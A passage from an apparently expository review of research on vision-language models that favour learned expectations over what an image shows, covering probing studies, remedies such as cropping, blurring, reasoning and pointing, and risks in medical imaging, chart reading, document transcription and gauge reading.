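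Colour seems to survive this loss, since Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' probes could still detect it close to the final layer. Counting legs, like outlining an object, depends on knowing where the parts are, so late layers might preserve the colour of a strawberry better than the number of a dog's legs. However, on Fu and colleagues' visual tasks, probes were about equally accurate at every layer, so whether researchers see a late loss depends on what they measure and how.

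### Is a readable answer a used answer?

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, applied the logit lens to three models' mistakes on POPE. In 68% to 91% of them, the right answer was the most probable token at some middle layer. Patching one position at a time almost never corrected a mistake. Zhang concludes that the answer readable in the middle layers does not cause the final answer.

That may be true, but neither half of the evidence is strong. In LLaVA-1.5, the middle layers favoured "yes" in nearly every case where the model wrongly said "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of the cases where it wrongly said "yes". Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern without recognising anything. (The other two models' counts are less one-sided.)

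The patching test was also very unlikely to correct a mistake. Suppose a picture contains a fork and the model wrongly says there is none. Zhang patched in a state from another picture, for which the model had correctly answered "no", and counted a success only if the answer became "yes". This was meant to ensure that a success couldn't come from copying the second picture's answer, but the added state already favoured "no". The failure to get "yes" is therefore weak evidence about whether the "yes" in the middle layers had any influence.

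*Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that describing a change differs from controlling it. The "prior" in this paper is a misleading sentence in the prompt, not something the model expects from training. The model is given a screenshot and has to say where a button is, while the text gives an outdated location. Gong and colleagues recorded the last token's state with this text, and again with an irrelevant sentence in place of the outdated location. They then looked for directions in which the two states typically differ.

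In four models, 32 directions out of 4,096 captured between 50% and 64% of the difference on new examples. When the researchers repeated the procedure with shuffled pairs, in which the two states came from different screenshots, the resulting directions captured less, 38% to 51%.

The properly paired directions were better, but they corrected errors hardly more often than the shuffled ones. Gong and colleagues took 66 cases in which the outdated location had misled a model, and removed a quarter of the change that lay along 16 of the directions. This restored the right answer in 60 cases with the paired directions and in 59 with the shuffled ones. The shuffled edits worked because they pointed mostly the same way as the paired edits on those examples. When the researchers used only the part of the shuffled edits that did not point that way, scaled to the same size, it restored 20 cases. A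 set of directions that describes an expectation well and corrects errors may therefore not be the only set that does.

### Are mirages two different failures?

In a mirage, a model describes an image that is missing. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studies two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to find out whether something similar happens when the image is present, and whether the models' internal states reveal it.

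Nobody can tell from an answer whether the model used the image, so Ben-Levi and colleagues ran each question with and without the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer when the image was missing. To prevent a probe from just recognising the topic, they had another model rephrase each question four times, and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question.

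Linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label from the residual stream 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier given only the words of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time, and was less accurate than the probe in every comparison. So the internal states contain information about the label beyond what the wording provides, though the margin was sometimes only one to three percentage points.

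Another type of probe reached much higher scores on the same pairs, 71% to 97%, by using the difference between a model's states with and without the image. But it may only detect that one answer describes an image and the other says there is none, because the label depends on how similar the two answers are and the states include those recorded while the model processes its answer.

Even a perfect probe would give only indirect evidence that the model ignored the picture, because its label depends on whether the answer is the same with and without the picture. As with the grey sidewalk, a model can use the picture and still give the same answer.

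Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages are two different failures. In one, which they call textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question and ignores the image. In the other, which they call a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. If they are right, removing questions with guessable wording would help with the first failure but not the second.

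Their evidence comes mostly from differences between tests. The probes worked best on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD. There, another AI model judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like answers needed the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a question helps:

index = ln(probability of the right answer, given the question) − ln(probability of the right answer, given only "What is the answer?")

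For Ovis2.5-2B, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the question typically made the right answer about a third less probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD can't come mainly from the text and must involve imagined images.

But a question can lead a model to a wrong answer through text alone, and if this happened often, we would expect a negative index. None of these measurements detects an imagined picture directly. When the researchers trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't, accuracy did not improve, although it might have if the two groups involved different mechanisms. They describe the division as a hypothesis. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which tries to train mirages away, also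 calls it a hypothesis and notes that nobody has tested it by intervening. Patching could test it. Replacing the states that represent an imagined scan should change the answer if the model relies on that scan, but not if it answers from the wording.

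## What makes a model rely more on the image?

A remedy can raise accuracy on altered pictures by giving the model better evidence or by weakening its expectation, but weakening the expectation makes errors on ordinary pictures more likely. In the earlier example of a blurred photograph, a dark streak favoured five legs over four by 10 to 1, but "four" was still the better answer. If a model had learned from trick pictures to expect four and five legs equally often, the same streak would lead it to give "five" a probability of 91%, although most such streaks are shadows. Worked examples in the prompt seem to have weakened the expectation in this way, since they made Qwen3-VL-235B somewhat worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals.

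A remedy can also stop a model from giving the usual answer without leading it to the right one. o4-mini mostly stopped answering "four" when given a hint that the animal was unusual, but it still miscounted the legs. So it helps to compare the gain in accuracy with the drop in the bias rate.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried four remedies on the altered pictures in CounterCount, which makes their sizes roughly comparable.

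| Remedy | Models | Change in accuracy | Change in bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that images may be altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

The remedies seem to have improved the counting itself, because accuracy rose by at least four fifths as much as the bias rate fell. If the models had only avoided the usual number and picked one of the other three options at random, accuracy would have risen by a third as much. But the gains are small. Even if combining the remedies gave the sum of their separate gains, which is unlikely, it would recover about 16 of the 42 points that models lose between ordinary and altered pictures.

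### Asking the model to look

The easiest fix to try is adding an instruction to the prompt. In VLMBias, Vo and colleagues told models to "answer only based on what is visible in the image", which raised average accuracy by 1.87 points. Asking the models to double-check their first answer raised it by 2.70 points, to 19.75%. For the animals, they also told the models to locate each leg before counting. This added 0.67 points, but GPT-4.1 gave the usual number of legs slightly more often than before.

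A request to double-check also hints that the first answer was wrong. Vo and colleagues tested the request on images of altered animals, logos and flags. To tell whether it made the models rely more on the image or just change their answers, we would also need to know how often it makes them change correct answers about ordinary ones.

Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that "Some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic" and asked them to count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose to 53.8%, while accuracy on the ordinary ones hardly changed. The same warning made almost no difference to people, whose accuracy on the altered pictures went from 97.5% to 97.8%.

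The warning therefore seems to do little harm, at least when the pictures are clear. If a picture is unclear, a model warned about alterations might mistake a shadow for an extra part. The wording also combines a warning with an instruction to count, and Alzahrani and colleagues did not test the two separately.

### Hiding what the picture shows

Removing the background helped much more than any of these prompts. Vo and colleagues cropped the animal pictures around the legs, cut the logos out of their surroundings, and redrew the flags, boards, illusions and grids to remove or change the familiar context. Average accuracy rose 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell 40.58 points to 35.12%.

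The rise in correct answers was only about half as large as the drop in the bias rate. Other mistakes rose from 7% to 27% of all answers, so the models often stopped giving the usual number but then miscounted.

The gain from cropping suggests that recognising the subject triggers the expectation. Cropping a picture of a five-legged dog to its legs adds no information about their number, but makes the dog harder to recognise. However, cropping also enlarges the legs and leaves less to search through, which could help a model count even if it had no expectation.

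Blurring separates these effects better. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues heavily blurred everything in the picture except the counted parts, which kept their size and position. This produced the 4.3-point gain in the table. The gain supports the idea that recognizing the object triggers the expected answer. So does Wang and colleagues' finding that models counted legs more accurately when the image tokens that identify the kind of animal were blocked.

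The smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean recognition matters less than background removal suggested. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that blurring can't fully prevent recognition, since the shape of a leg or a feather may reveal a bird. Stronger blurring could make it unclear whether the parts belong to one animal or several. The 4.3 points may also overstate the effect of recognition, because a single sharp area in a blurred picture shows the model where to look.

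Hiding the subject can make a model worse at ordinary pictures. When Vo and colleagues cropped their animal pictures, the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-S answered "four" less often (78.30% of the time instead of 99.43%), but its overall accuracy fell from 49.71% to 41.95%. If half of the pictures showed ordinary four-legged animals, its accuracy on those must have fallen from about 99% to at most 84%. The model had been getting ordinary animals right by expecting four legs, and it couldn't count well enough to do as well without that expectation.

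Both methods also require someone to know which part of the picture matters. A model that could itself find the parts to count might not need the blurring.

### Letting the model reason

Vo and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning reduces bias but that too much of it harms accuracy. They grouped the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 by how many reasoning tokens the model had used. As the number of tokens increased, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling.

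The models chose how long to reason, so the groups contain different questions. With tools, for example, o4-mini spent an average of 2.3 seconds on the illusions and 16.6 seconds on the chess pieces. The peak of 40% may therefore reflect the kinds of questions that prompt a moderate amount of reasoning. The later fall could mean that models reason longest when they are stuck. The fall is also based on few answers, since o3's longest group contains only one and o4-mini's contains 13.

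Alzahrani and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the same four models on the same pictures with reasoning switched on and off. The 3.8-point gain comes from this comparison, and it grew to 4.6 points when the models completed a sentence instead of choosing an option. With reasoning on, the limit for each answer rose from 128 tokens to 16,384. Each model had one run with some randomness in its answers, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

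Reasoning can only help if the model uses it. In VLMBias, o3 produced no reasoning tokens for 36.1% of questions. Vo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. That would fit the high confidence that o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported in their answers, but nobody asked o3 how confident it was.

### Tools for looking closer

A model with tools can run code to crop or enlarge part of a picture before it answers. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini on the largest version of each picture, first without tools and then in ChatGPT, where it had tools. Accuracy rose from 23.18% without tools to 25.08% with them.

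o4-mini used its tools on 29.66% of the questions and answered 51.59% of those correctly. Vo and colleagues conclude that tools are highly effective but underused. But o4-mini itself determined when to use them, so these may have been questions it could answer anyway. If the tools had raised accuracy on these questions from the no-tools average in each domain, the overall gain would have been about seven points instead of 1.9.

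o4-mini used tools on 39.56% of the animal questions. It answered only 8.33% of those correctly and still gave the usual number of legs for 79.17%. So using tools more often probably would not have helped much, at least for counting legs.

### When someone else does the zooming

*Seeing What Is Actually There* removes the choice of whether to use a tool. Its test, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered pictures in five domains: missing parts of objects, unusual numbers of parts, changed fashion logos, changed everyday objects, and brain scans. In the scans, the researchers replaced the tumour region with the same region from another type of MRI scan, so its contrast no longer matches the tissue around it. The model only has to notice the mismatch, not make a diagnosis.

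A companion test, PriVE-Tools, adds a view that a tool might produce, such as a crop, an enlarged panel next to the full picture, or a box around the relevant part. The researchers prepared these views in advance around the altered part, without labels or hints about the answer. They also showed the model the original and altered pictures together, with neutral labels, and asked it to compare them.

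The table shows average accuracy across the five domains. The last three columns give the change in accuracy compared with the altered picture alone.

| Model | Original | Altered | Both pictures | Crop | Zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | +7.8 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | +0.7 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | +10.1 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
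| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | +9.5 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | +4.4 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | +4.0 | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | −8.0 | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | +11.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

Crops and zoom panels helped the two commercial models but mostly made the open ones worse. The paper suggests that the open models can't reliably use the extra view. That is plausible, but two models are too few to say much about commercial models in general.

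The effects also depended on what had been altered.

| Domain | Altered picture alone | Both pictures | Best of crop, zoom and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 52.8% | −17.4 | −4.3 (crop) |
| Number of parts | 17.0% | +12.1 | −3.1 (zoom) |
| Fashion logos | 29.5% | +9.9 | −2.5 (zoom) |
| Everyday objects | 53.9% | +12.6 | +4.4 (crop) |
| Brain scans | 34.6% | +7.8 | +5.3 (zoom) |

(The box had incomplete results for fashion logos and everyday objects, so the last column leaves it out for those two.)

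Showing models the original picture alongside the altered one helped in four domains but made them much worse at noticing missing parts. On missing parts, InternVL3.5-8B fell from 31.0% to 1.2%. The paper suggests that the original strengthens the expectation or makes the task harder. The models may also have mixed up the two pictures, since the missing part is visible in the original.

Some of the gains from showing a model pairs of pictures are smaller than they look. When objects had an unusual number of parts, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the usual answer 23.6 percentage points less often with both pictures, but its accuracy fell by half a point. It replaced almost all of those usual answers with unclear answers or other wrong ones. Asking for a comparison also suggests that the pictures differ. The researchers always paired an original with an altered version, so we can't tell whether a model would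 report a difference that isn't there between two ordinary pictures.

In PriVE-Tools, even an ideal view of the altered part did not improve counting on average, whereas in VLMBias, a treatment that included crops raised accuracy by 21 points. The tests differ in several ways, but one difference fits the idea that recognising the subject triggers the expected answer. The VLMBias treatment also removed the background, which made the subject harder to recognise. In PriVE-Tools, the zoom panel leaves the whole subject in view, and the prompt states the usual fact before asking the question. More visual evidence may help little if the expectation stays just as strong.

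PriVE-Bench is also a harsher test than most everyday questions because it states the usual fact. The researchers switched reasoning off where they could, and a model that chose its own views and reasoned about them might do better. They measured the benefit of the views only on altered pictures, so we don't know whether a crop would lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Subtracting the expectation

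Another approach leaves the picture and prompt alone and changes how the model turns its scores into an answer. Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding in 2023 to reduce hallucination. It runs the model twice, once with the picture and once with a version distorted by random noise, and combines the two logits for each possible next token:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the picture − α × logit with the distorted picture

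The number α sets the strength of the correction. The idea is that a model with a distorted picture has to rely more on its expectation, so subtracting that run removes some of the expectation from the answer. Here is an example with invented logits for a five-legged dog and α = 1:

| | "four" | "five" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 12 | 11 |
| Distorted picture | 11 | 8 |
| Adjusted | 13 | 14 |

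With the clear picture alone, "four" is 2.7 times as probable as "five". After the adjustment, "five" is 2.7 times as probable as "four".

In terms of Bayes' rule, suppose that the distorted run reflects only the prior. "Five" then starts 3 points behind, and the clear picture moves it up by 2, which isn't enough. Setting α to 1 counts those 2 points twice, which is sensible if the model gives the picture half the weight it should, but exaggerates weak evidence if the model already weighs the picture properly. In that case, a streak that favours a fifth leg by 10 to 1 would count as if it favoured one by 100 to 1.

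A model's answers about a distorted picture may also be a poor measure of its prior. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ViLP test, asked GPT-4o questions whose expected answer was correct. When the prompt included the usual fact that the test uses as a misleading statement, but no picture, GPT-4o got 92.33% right. It did worse with heavily blurred or pixelated pictures, so degrading the picture didn't simply return the model to its expectation.

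In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), Yin and colleagues argued that the method's improvements on POPE came largely from two side effects. The adjustment pushed yes-or-no answers in one direction, which happened to suit the test, and an added rule that discards improbable tokens made the model choose its most probable answer more consistently. POPE doesn't test counting, so we can't tell from the original gains or the criticism how well the method would work for counting legs. The method also roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to process two pictures.

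### Turning up attention to the right place

An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into attention weights. In the attention experiment described earlier, Alzahrani and colleagues changed the scores of image tokens in selected heads:

new score = old score + ln α, for tokens that cover the counted part

new score = old score + ln β, for all other image tokens

Adding ln α multiplies a token's weight by α before the weights are rescaled. For example, if a head places 4% of its attention on a dog's legs, setting α to 3 and β to 1 raises this to about 11%. Setting β to 0 reduces the head's attention to the rest of the picture to zero.

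The 12 settings combined an α of 2 or 3, a β of 1 or 0, and the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that already attended most selectively to the marked area. With the best setting for each model, the gain ranged from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Choosing the best of 12 settings on the same pictures used to measure the gain inflates that gain. Suppose no setting has a real effect, but each one randomly changes 30 of the 554 answers from right to wrong or the reverse. If the settings were independent, the best of the 12 would still appear to add about 1.6 points. The real settings overlap, so the inflation is probably smaller, but a fair estimate would require choosing the setting on one set of pictures and measuring the gain on another.

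Alzahrani and colleagues present the result as an upper-bound diagnosis, not a finished remedy. The method needs hand-marked regions and access to the model's internals. Steering vectors also need that access, and they can turn right answers into wrong ones.

### Models trained to point

Some models learn during training to give the coordinates of each object they count. Vo and colleagues tested three of them, Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B, on VLMBias. The three models averaged 36.02%, about twice the score of the five commercial models, although Moondream has only 2 billion parameters.

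| Domain | Five commercial models | Three pointing models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 56.35% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 15.22% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 50.28% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.25% | 32.06% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 38.69% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 53.37% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 6.15% |

An ordinary model can answer "four" without finding any legs. Pointing addresses this by making the model locate the parts to be counted. For the counting questions, Vo and colleagues used the number of coordinates Moondream listed as its answer, which was right 74.36% of the time on the animals.

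The two Molmo models can answer with or without pointing, and they pointed for about half of the questions. When they pointed at the animals' legs, they were right 83% and 90% of the time. As with o4-mini's tools, this could partly reflect which questions they pointed on. A change of wording provides better evidence that pointing helps. The Molmo models pointed 63% of the time when given instructions such as "Count the legs of this animal", compared with 39% for questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" On the same pictures, their accuracy was 45.3% with the instructions and 29.5% with the questions. For the commercial models, the same change in wording made a difference of only 1.2 points in accuracy.

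Pointing doesn't help everywhere. The models still did badly on logos, and they did worse than the commercial models on the patterned grids. When Molmo-7B-D pointed at chess and xiangqi pieces, it was right only 7.83% of the time, compared with 24.31% overall. Locating many small things one by one can itself introduce errors.

These models also differ from the commercial ones in much more than pointing, so the comparison can't show how much their pointing training contributed. Vo and colleagues checked only the five commercial models on unaltered pictures. They therefore didn't test whether the pointing models often point at legs that aren't there, which might make a model do well on five-legged dogs and badly on ordinary ones.

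### Training on good and bad pictures

In ordinary preference training, a model receives a picture and a question with a good and a bad answer, and learns to favour the good one. It can sometimes tell the answers apart from the text alone. Luo and colleagues tried to address this with Image-DPO, which keeps the question and answer the same and varies the picture, so the model can only tell the two cases apart by the picture. One picture supports the answer, and the other is blurred, pixelated or edited. Training raises the probability of the answer given the good picture relative to its probability given the bad one.

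The models helped make their own training data. They wrote instructions for image generators and editors based on existing photographs, then wrote questions and answers about the resulting images.

The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores changed on ViLP's pictures with expected and unexpected answers, with and without the statement that reinforces the expectation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
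| Unexpected answers, with the statement | 29.67% | 34.17% |
| Unexpected answers, without it | 37.67% | 39.33% |
| Expected answers, with the statement | 71.33% | 75.00% |
| Expected answers, without it | 65.67% | 68.00% |

Accuracy rose on both kinds of picture, so there is no sign that the model simply learned to expect tricks. Luo and colleagues also trained a model in the ordinary way on similarly corrupted pictures, and it scored 31% on unexpected answers with the statement. That suggests the comparison between pictures matters, not just the extra variety.

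The gains are modest, however. Without the statement, the model got about ten more of the 600 unexpected answers right. Another model, Cambrian-8B, improved by 12.16 points with the statement, but it had often failed to answer in one word as instructed, which the test counts as wrong. Some of its improvement may come from following the format better. Both models are old, and we can't tell from these results how much a current one would gain.

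Image-DPO also doesn't directly train a model to handle a clear picture that contradicts its expectation. Training on a blurred picture of an ordinary dog makes the model less sure of the answer "four" when the legs aren't visible, which is when Bayes' rule favours relying on expectation.

Training on clear pictures of five-legged dogs would directly address the conflict between expectation and image, but it is also the remedy most likely to teach a model to expect altered images. A good test would include altered things that were not in the training data, to check that the model relies on the image and hasn't just learned that dogs can have five legs. It would also include ordinary photographs of dogs with one leg hidden behind another, because a model that had learned to disregard its expectations altogether might say that those dogs have three legs.

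## Can these models be trusted with tasks that depend on looking?

The answer depends partly on how often something unusual appears, because average accuracy mostly reflects ordinary images. Suppose a factory has a model check 1,000 photographs of a part, and 10 of them show an anomaly. Nobody has measured the bias rate for such photographs, so this example uses the 39.1% that models averaged on the altered pictures in CounterCount. At that rate, the model would report about four of the ten anomalies as normal, which would lower its overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A model that ignored the photographs and called every part normal would be 99% accurate.

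The factory should therefore measure accuracy on anomalies separately, and it needs more than ten anomalies to do that. If the true miss rate were 39.1%, the model could easily miss from one to seven of the ten. Estimating the rate to within 10 points would take about 90 anomalies, which at this frequency means searching through about 9,000 photographs.

### Medical images

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from medical images that didn't exist. They told the model that one image was attached, then asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They ran this prompt 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI scan, a heart tracing (ECG), a pathology image and a picture of a mole.

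The most common results included "normal" and no diagnosis at all, for example when the model detected that the image was missing. But diagnoses of disease were more common overall, and often included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

This lean towards disease may itself be an expectation learned in training. Medical pictures in textbooks and online probably show disease more often than the scans of ordinary patients do, and a request for a "final diagnosis" suggests there is something to diagnose. The false statement about an attachment also makes mirages more likely, so these results don't measure how often the error happens in everyday use.

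Other prompts can produce a false "normal". When asked whether a missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, GPT-5 reported clear lungs and no acute abnormality. This could be more dangerous than falsely reporting a heart attack, because a doctor would probably check a reported heart attack but might not look again at a scan the model had called normal.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on clinical questions with images, taken from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. The JAMA questions describe the patient in so much detail that a high score is weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

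The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said nobody could answer without the picture. Random guessing would get 20% of them right.

| Model | With the picture | Without it | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 36% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | none |

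GPT-4o scored so low without the picture because it often refused to answer. That is the right response, but the test counts it as a mistake.

The answer options seem to have helped the other models. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell to 20%, the level of chance. With the picture, the same change raised its accuracy to 90.9%, presumably because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. A patient's scan doesn't come with a list of options, so neither score is a good guide to how well the model would do in a clinic.

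In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions so that a different option was correct in each. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers. But a model that kept its original answers would have got hardly any questions right after the change, so GPT-5 must often have used the new picture. The new pictures may also be harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge. We would need to know how many of the new mistakes repeated the old answer before attributing the drop to expectation.

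### Charts with new data

In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 440 chart questions from three existing tests and recreated the charts in code. They then changed the data to produce ten new versions of each chart and calculated the new answers, usually keeping the question the same.

The table covers only the charts that a model had read correctly in their original form. ChartQA has mostly conventional charts, CharXiv has scientific figures, and ChartMuseum has more varied designs.

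| Test | Models | Right on the new version | Repeated the old answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3% | 14.9% | 37.8% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 15.8% | 43.2% |

One ChartMuseum question asks which "time waster" takes up the longest part of people's lives. The correct answer was watching television until the chart's data was changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered "Watching TV" when shown the new chart, and its explanation fitted the original better. The model may have memorised the original chart, which was public.

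Repeated answers made up only 7% to 28% of the failures, and some of those repeats were probably due to chance.

The low scores in the table also partly reflect how Jiang and colleagues selected the charts. A model gets some of the original charts right by luck, and it won't always be lucky again on the new versions. Across all CharXiv questions, including those the models had first got wrong, the commercial models answered 59.2% correctly with the original charts and 61.6% with the new ones, so the new data didn't make them less accurate overall.

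ChartMuseum is better evidence of a real problem. The commercial models' accuracy fell from 56.7% on all the original charts to 44.7% on the new versions, while redrawing the charts with their original data barely changed it (57.1%). Some new versions were harder, such as one that required inferring a month the axis didn't label. Still, a model's score on published charts may not hold for a business's own charts. Private charts can't be in the training data, which should make repeated answers rarer, but the more common kind of mistake could remain.

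### Documents

Many organisations now use vision-language models to copy text from scanned pages, instead of optical character recognition (OCR) software, which traditionally reads characters without a language model. A vision-language model may "correct" a misspelling as it copies, which is a problem if the document is a contract or a piece of evidence.

To measure this, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, made 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters. In one version, they shuffled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". The pages were perfectly legible. The researchers asked 15 systems to extract the text, without mentioning the misspellings. The table gives results for six of them on the English pages, and its last column is the product of the other two.

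| System | Scrambled words copied wrongly | Share of these mistakes that restored the real word | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

The middle column shows the share of a model's mistakes that are rewrites, though Lee and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of all altered words that the model rewrites. Rewriting is therefore much rarer than their wording suggests. An English page had about 44 scrambled words, and GPT-5.4 mini would restore one roughly every three pages. That may not matter for a search index, but it could for a legal record, because nothing in the copy marks the change.

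Models restore words more often when the real word is easy to guess. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. It also never restored a word whose letters the researchers had replaced at random.

Misspellings seem to cause mistakes elsewhere on the page. On pages with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%, or about 14 extra mistakes per page. Lee and colleagues suspect that these mistakes and the restoring of scrambled words have a common cause, since models that restore more words also tend to make more of these mistakes. But restoring a word can't by itself explain an error in a word that was already correct.

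Gemini 3 Flash hardly had either problem, but it failed to process 44 of the 500 English pages in at least one version. Its results show that rewriting is not inevitable in a vision-language model.

In real documents, text may also be missing or unreadable. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. (CER, the character error rate, is the number of character errors in a copy relative to the length of the text.) Historians and human rights investigators use this archive to establish what happened to particular people.

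The researchers told each system that accepted instructions to preserve the spelling, not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible. Qwen 3.6 still corrected the misspelling "avejas" to "abejas" (bees), although it left "permamentes" unchanged. Several models filled an unreadable patch of the page with plausible words, which differed from model to model. Some added names to lists of people or replaced one person or country with another, usually where the original was clearly legible.

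Gardella and colleagues give examples of these mistakes, not rates, so we don't know how common they are. The mistakes would barely affect the character error rate. Replacing a six-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters changes only 0.3% of the characters, but the transcript could then list the wrong person as present at an interrogation.

### Gauges and other instruments

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, which found the preference for 10:10 on clocks, also covers pressure gauges, rulers, water meters and other instruments. The best of the 18 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right unit for 96.2% of the real photographs but the right value for only 30.7%. It got 80.2% of digital displays fully correct, but only 31.5% of dials.

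Expectation seems to play a part, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave round readings such as 10 and 20 far more often than they occurred. But a person who can't see exactly where a needle points may also round to the nearest ten. In the examples the paper analyses, models generally understood how to read the instrument but misjudged the pointer by a tick or so. Detailed instructions on reading each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.6 points. Poor perception therefore looks like the main problem, and models probably rely on expectation when they can't see the detail they need.

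Newer models have trouble reading moving instruments. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) filmed a circular gauge, a linear gauge and a Vernier scale at various speeds. They found that GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and related models had only a limited ability to follow the needle and interpret the scale, and judged the models too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring.

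### When the image never arrives

Suppose a hospital's software sends each X-ray to a model with the request "Describe the attached chest X-ray", and another program files the reply. If an upload fails but the request still reaches the model, the model may describe an X-ray it never received. The description will look like any other report, and no step produces an error message, so the hospital may never find out. Asadi and colleagues call this a silent failure, and warn that it can spread when other programs act on the invented report.

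Model makers' chat apps usually detect more missing images than their APIs do, but they lost this advantage when Asadi and colleagues added "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt. Software that handles images may well add a line like this automatically.

The hospital can use ordinary code, instead of relying on the model, to check that a request contains an image, that the file opens and that it isn't blank. These checks would catch a lost upload, but not a scan of the wrong patient.

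Asadi and colleagues also suggest running each question with and without the image and comparing the answers before releasing one. They report that a heart-imaging system with this and other safeguards had a mirage rate of zero and was still as accurate in its diagnoses. The comparison requires at least one extra run per question. It can also raise false alarms, because a model may answer "normal" without the scan when the scan is in fact normal.

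### Will the model decline to answer?

Sometimes a model receives an image that doesn't contain the answer. It should then abstain, meaning say that it can't tell. He and Chen (2026) tested this in *From Knowing to Abstaining* with questions about unedited photographs, where half of the questions couldn't be answered from the photograph. They first asked the model each question directly, then asked it to judge whether the question was answerable.

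| Models | Prompt | Abstained when it should | Answered when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Direct question | 11.4% | 100% |
| Eight open models | "Is it answerable?" | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three commercial models | Direct question | 16.3% | 98.0% |
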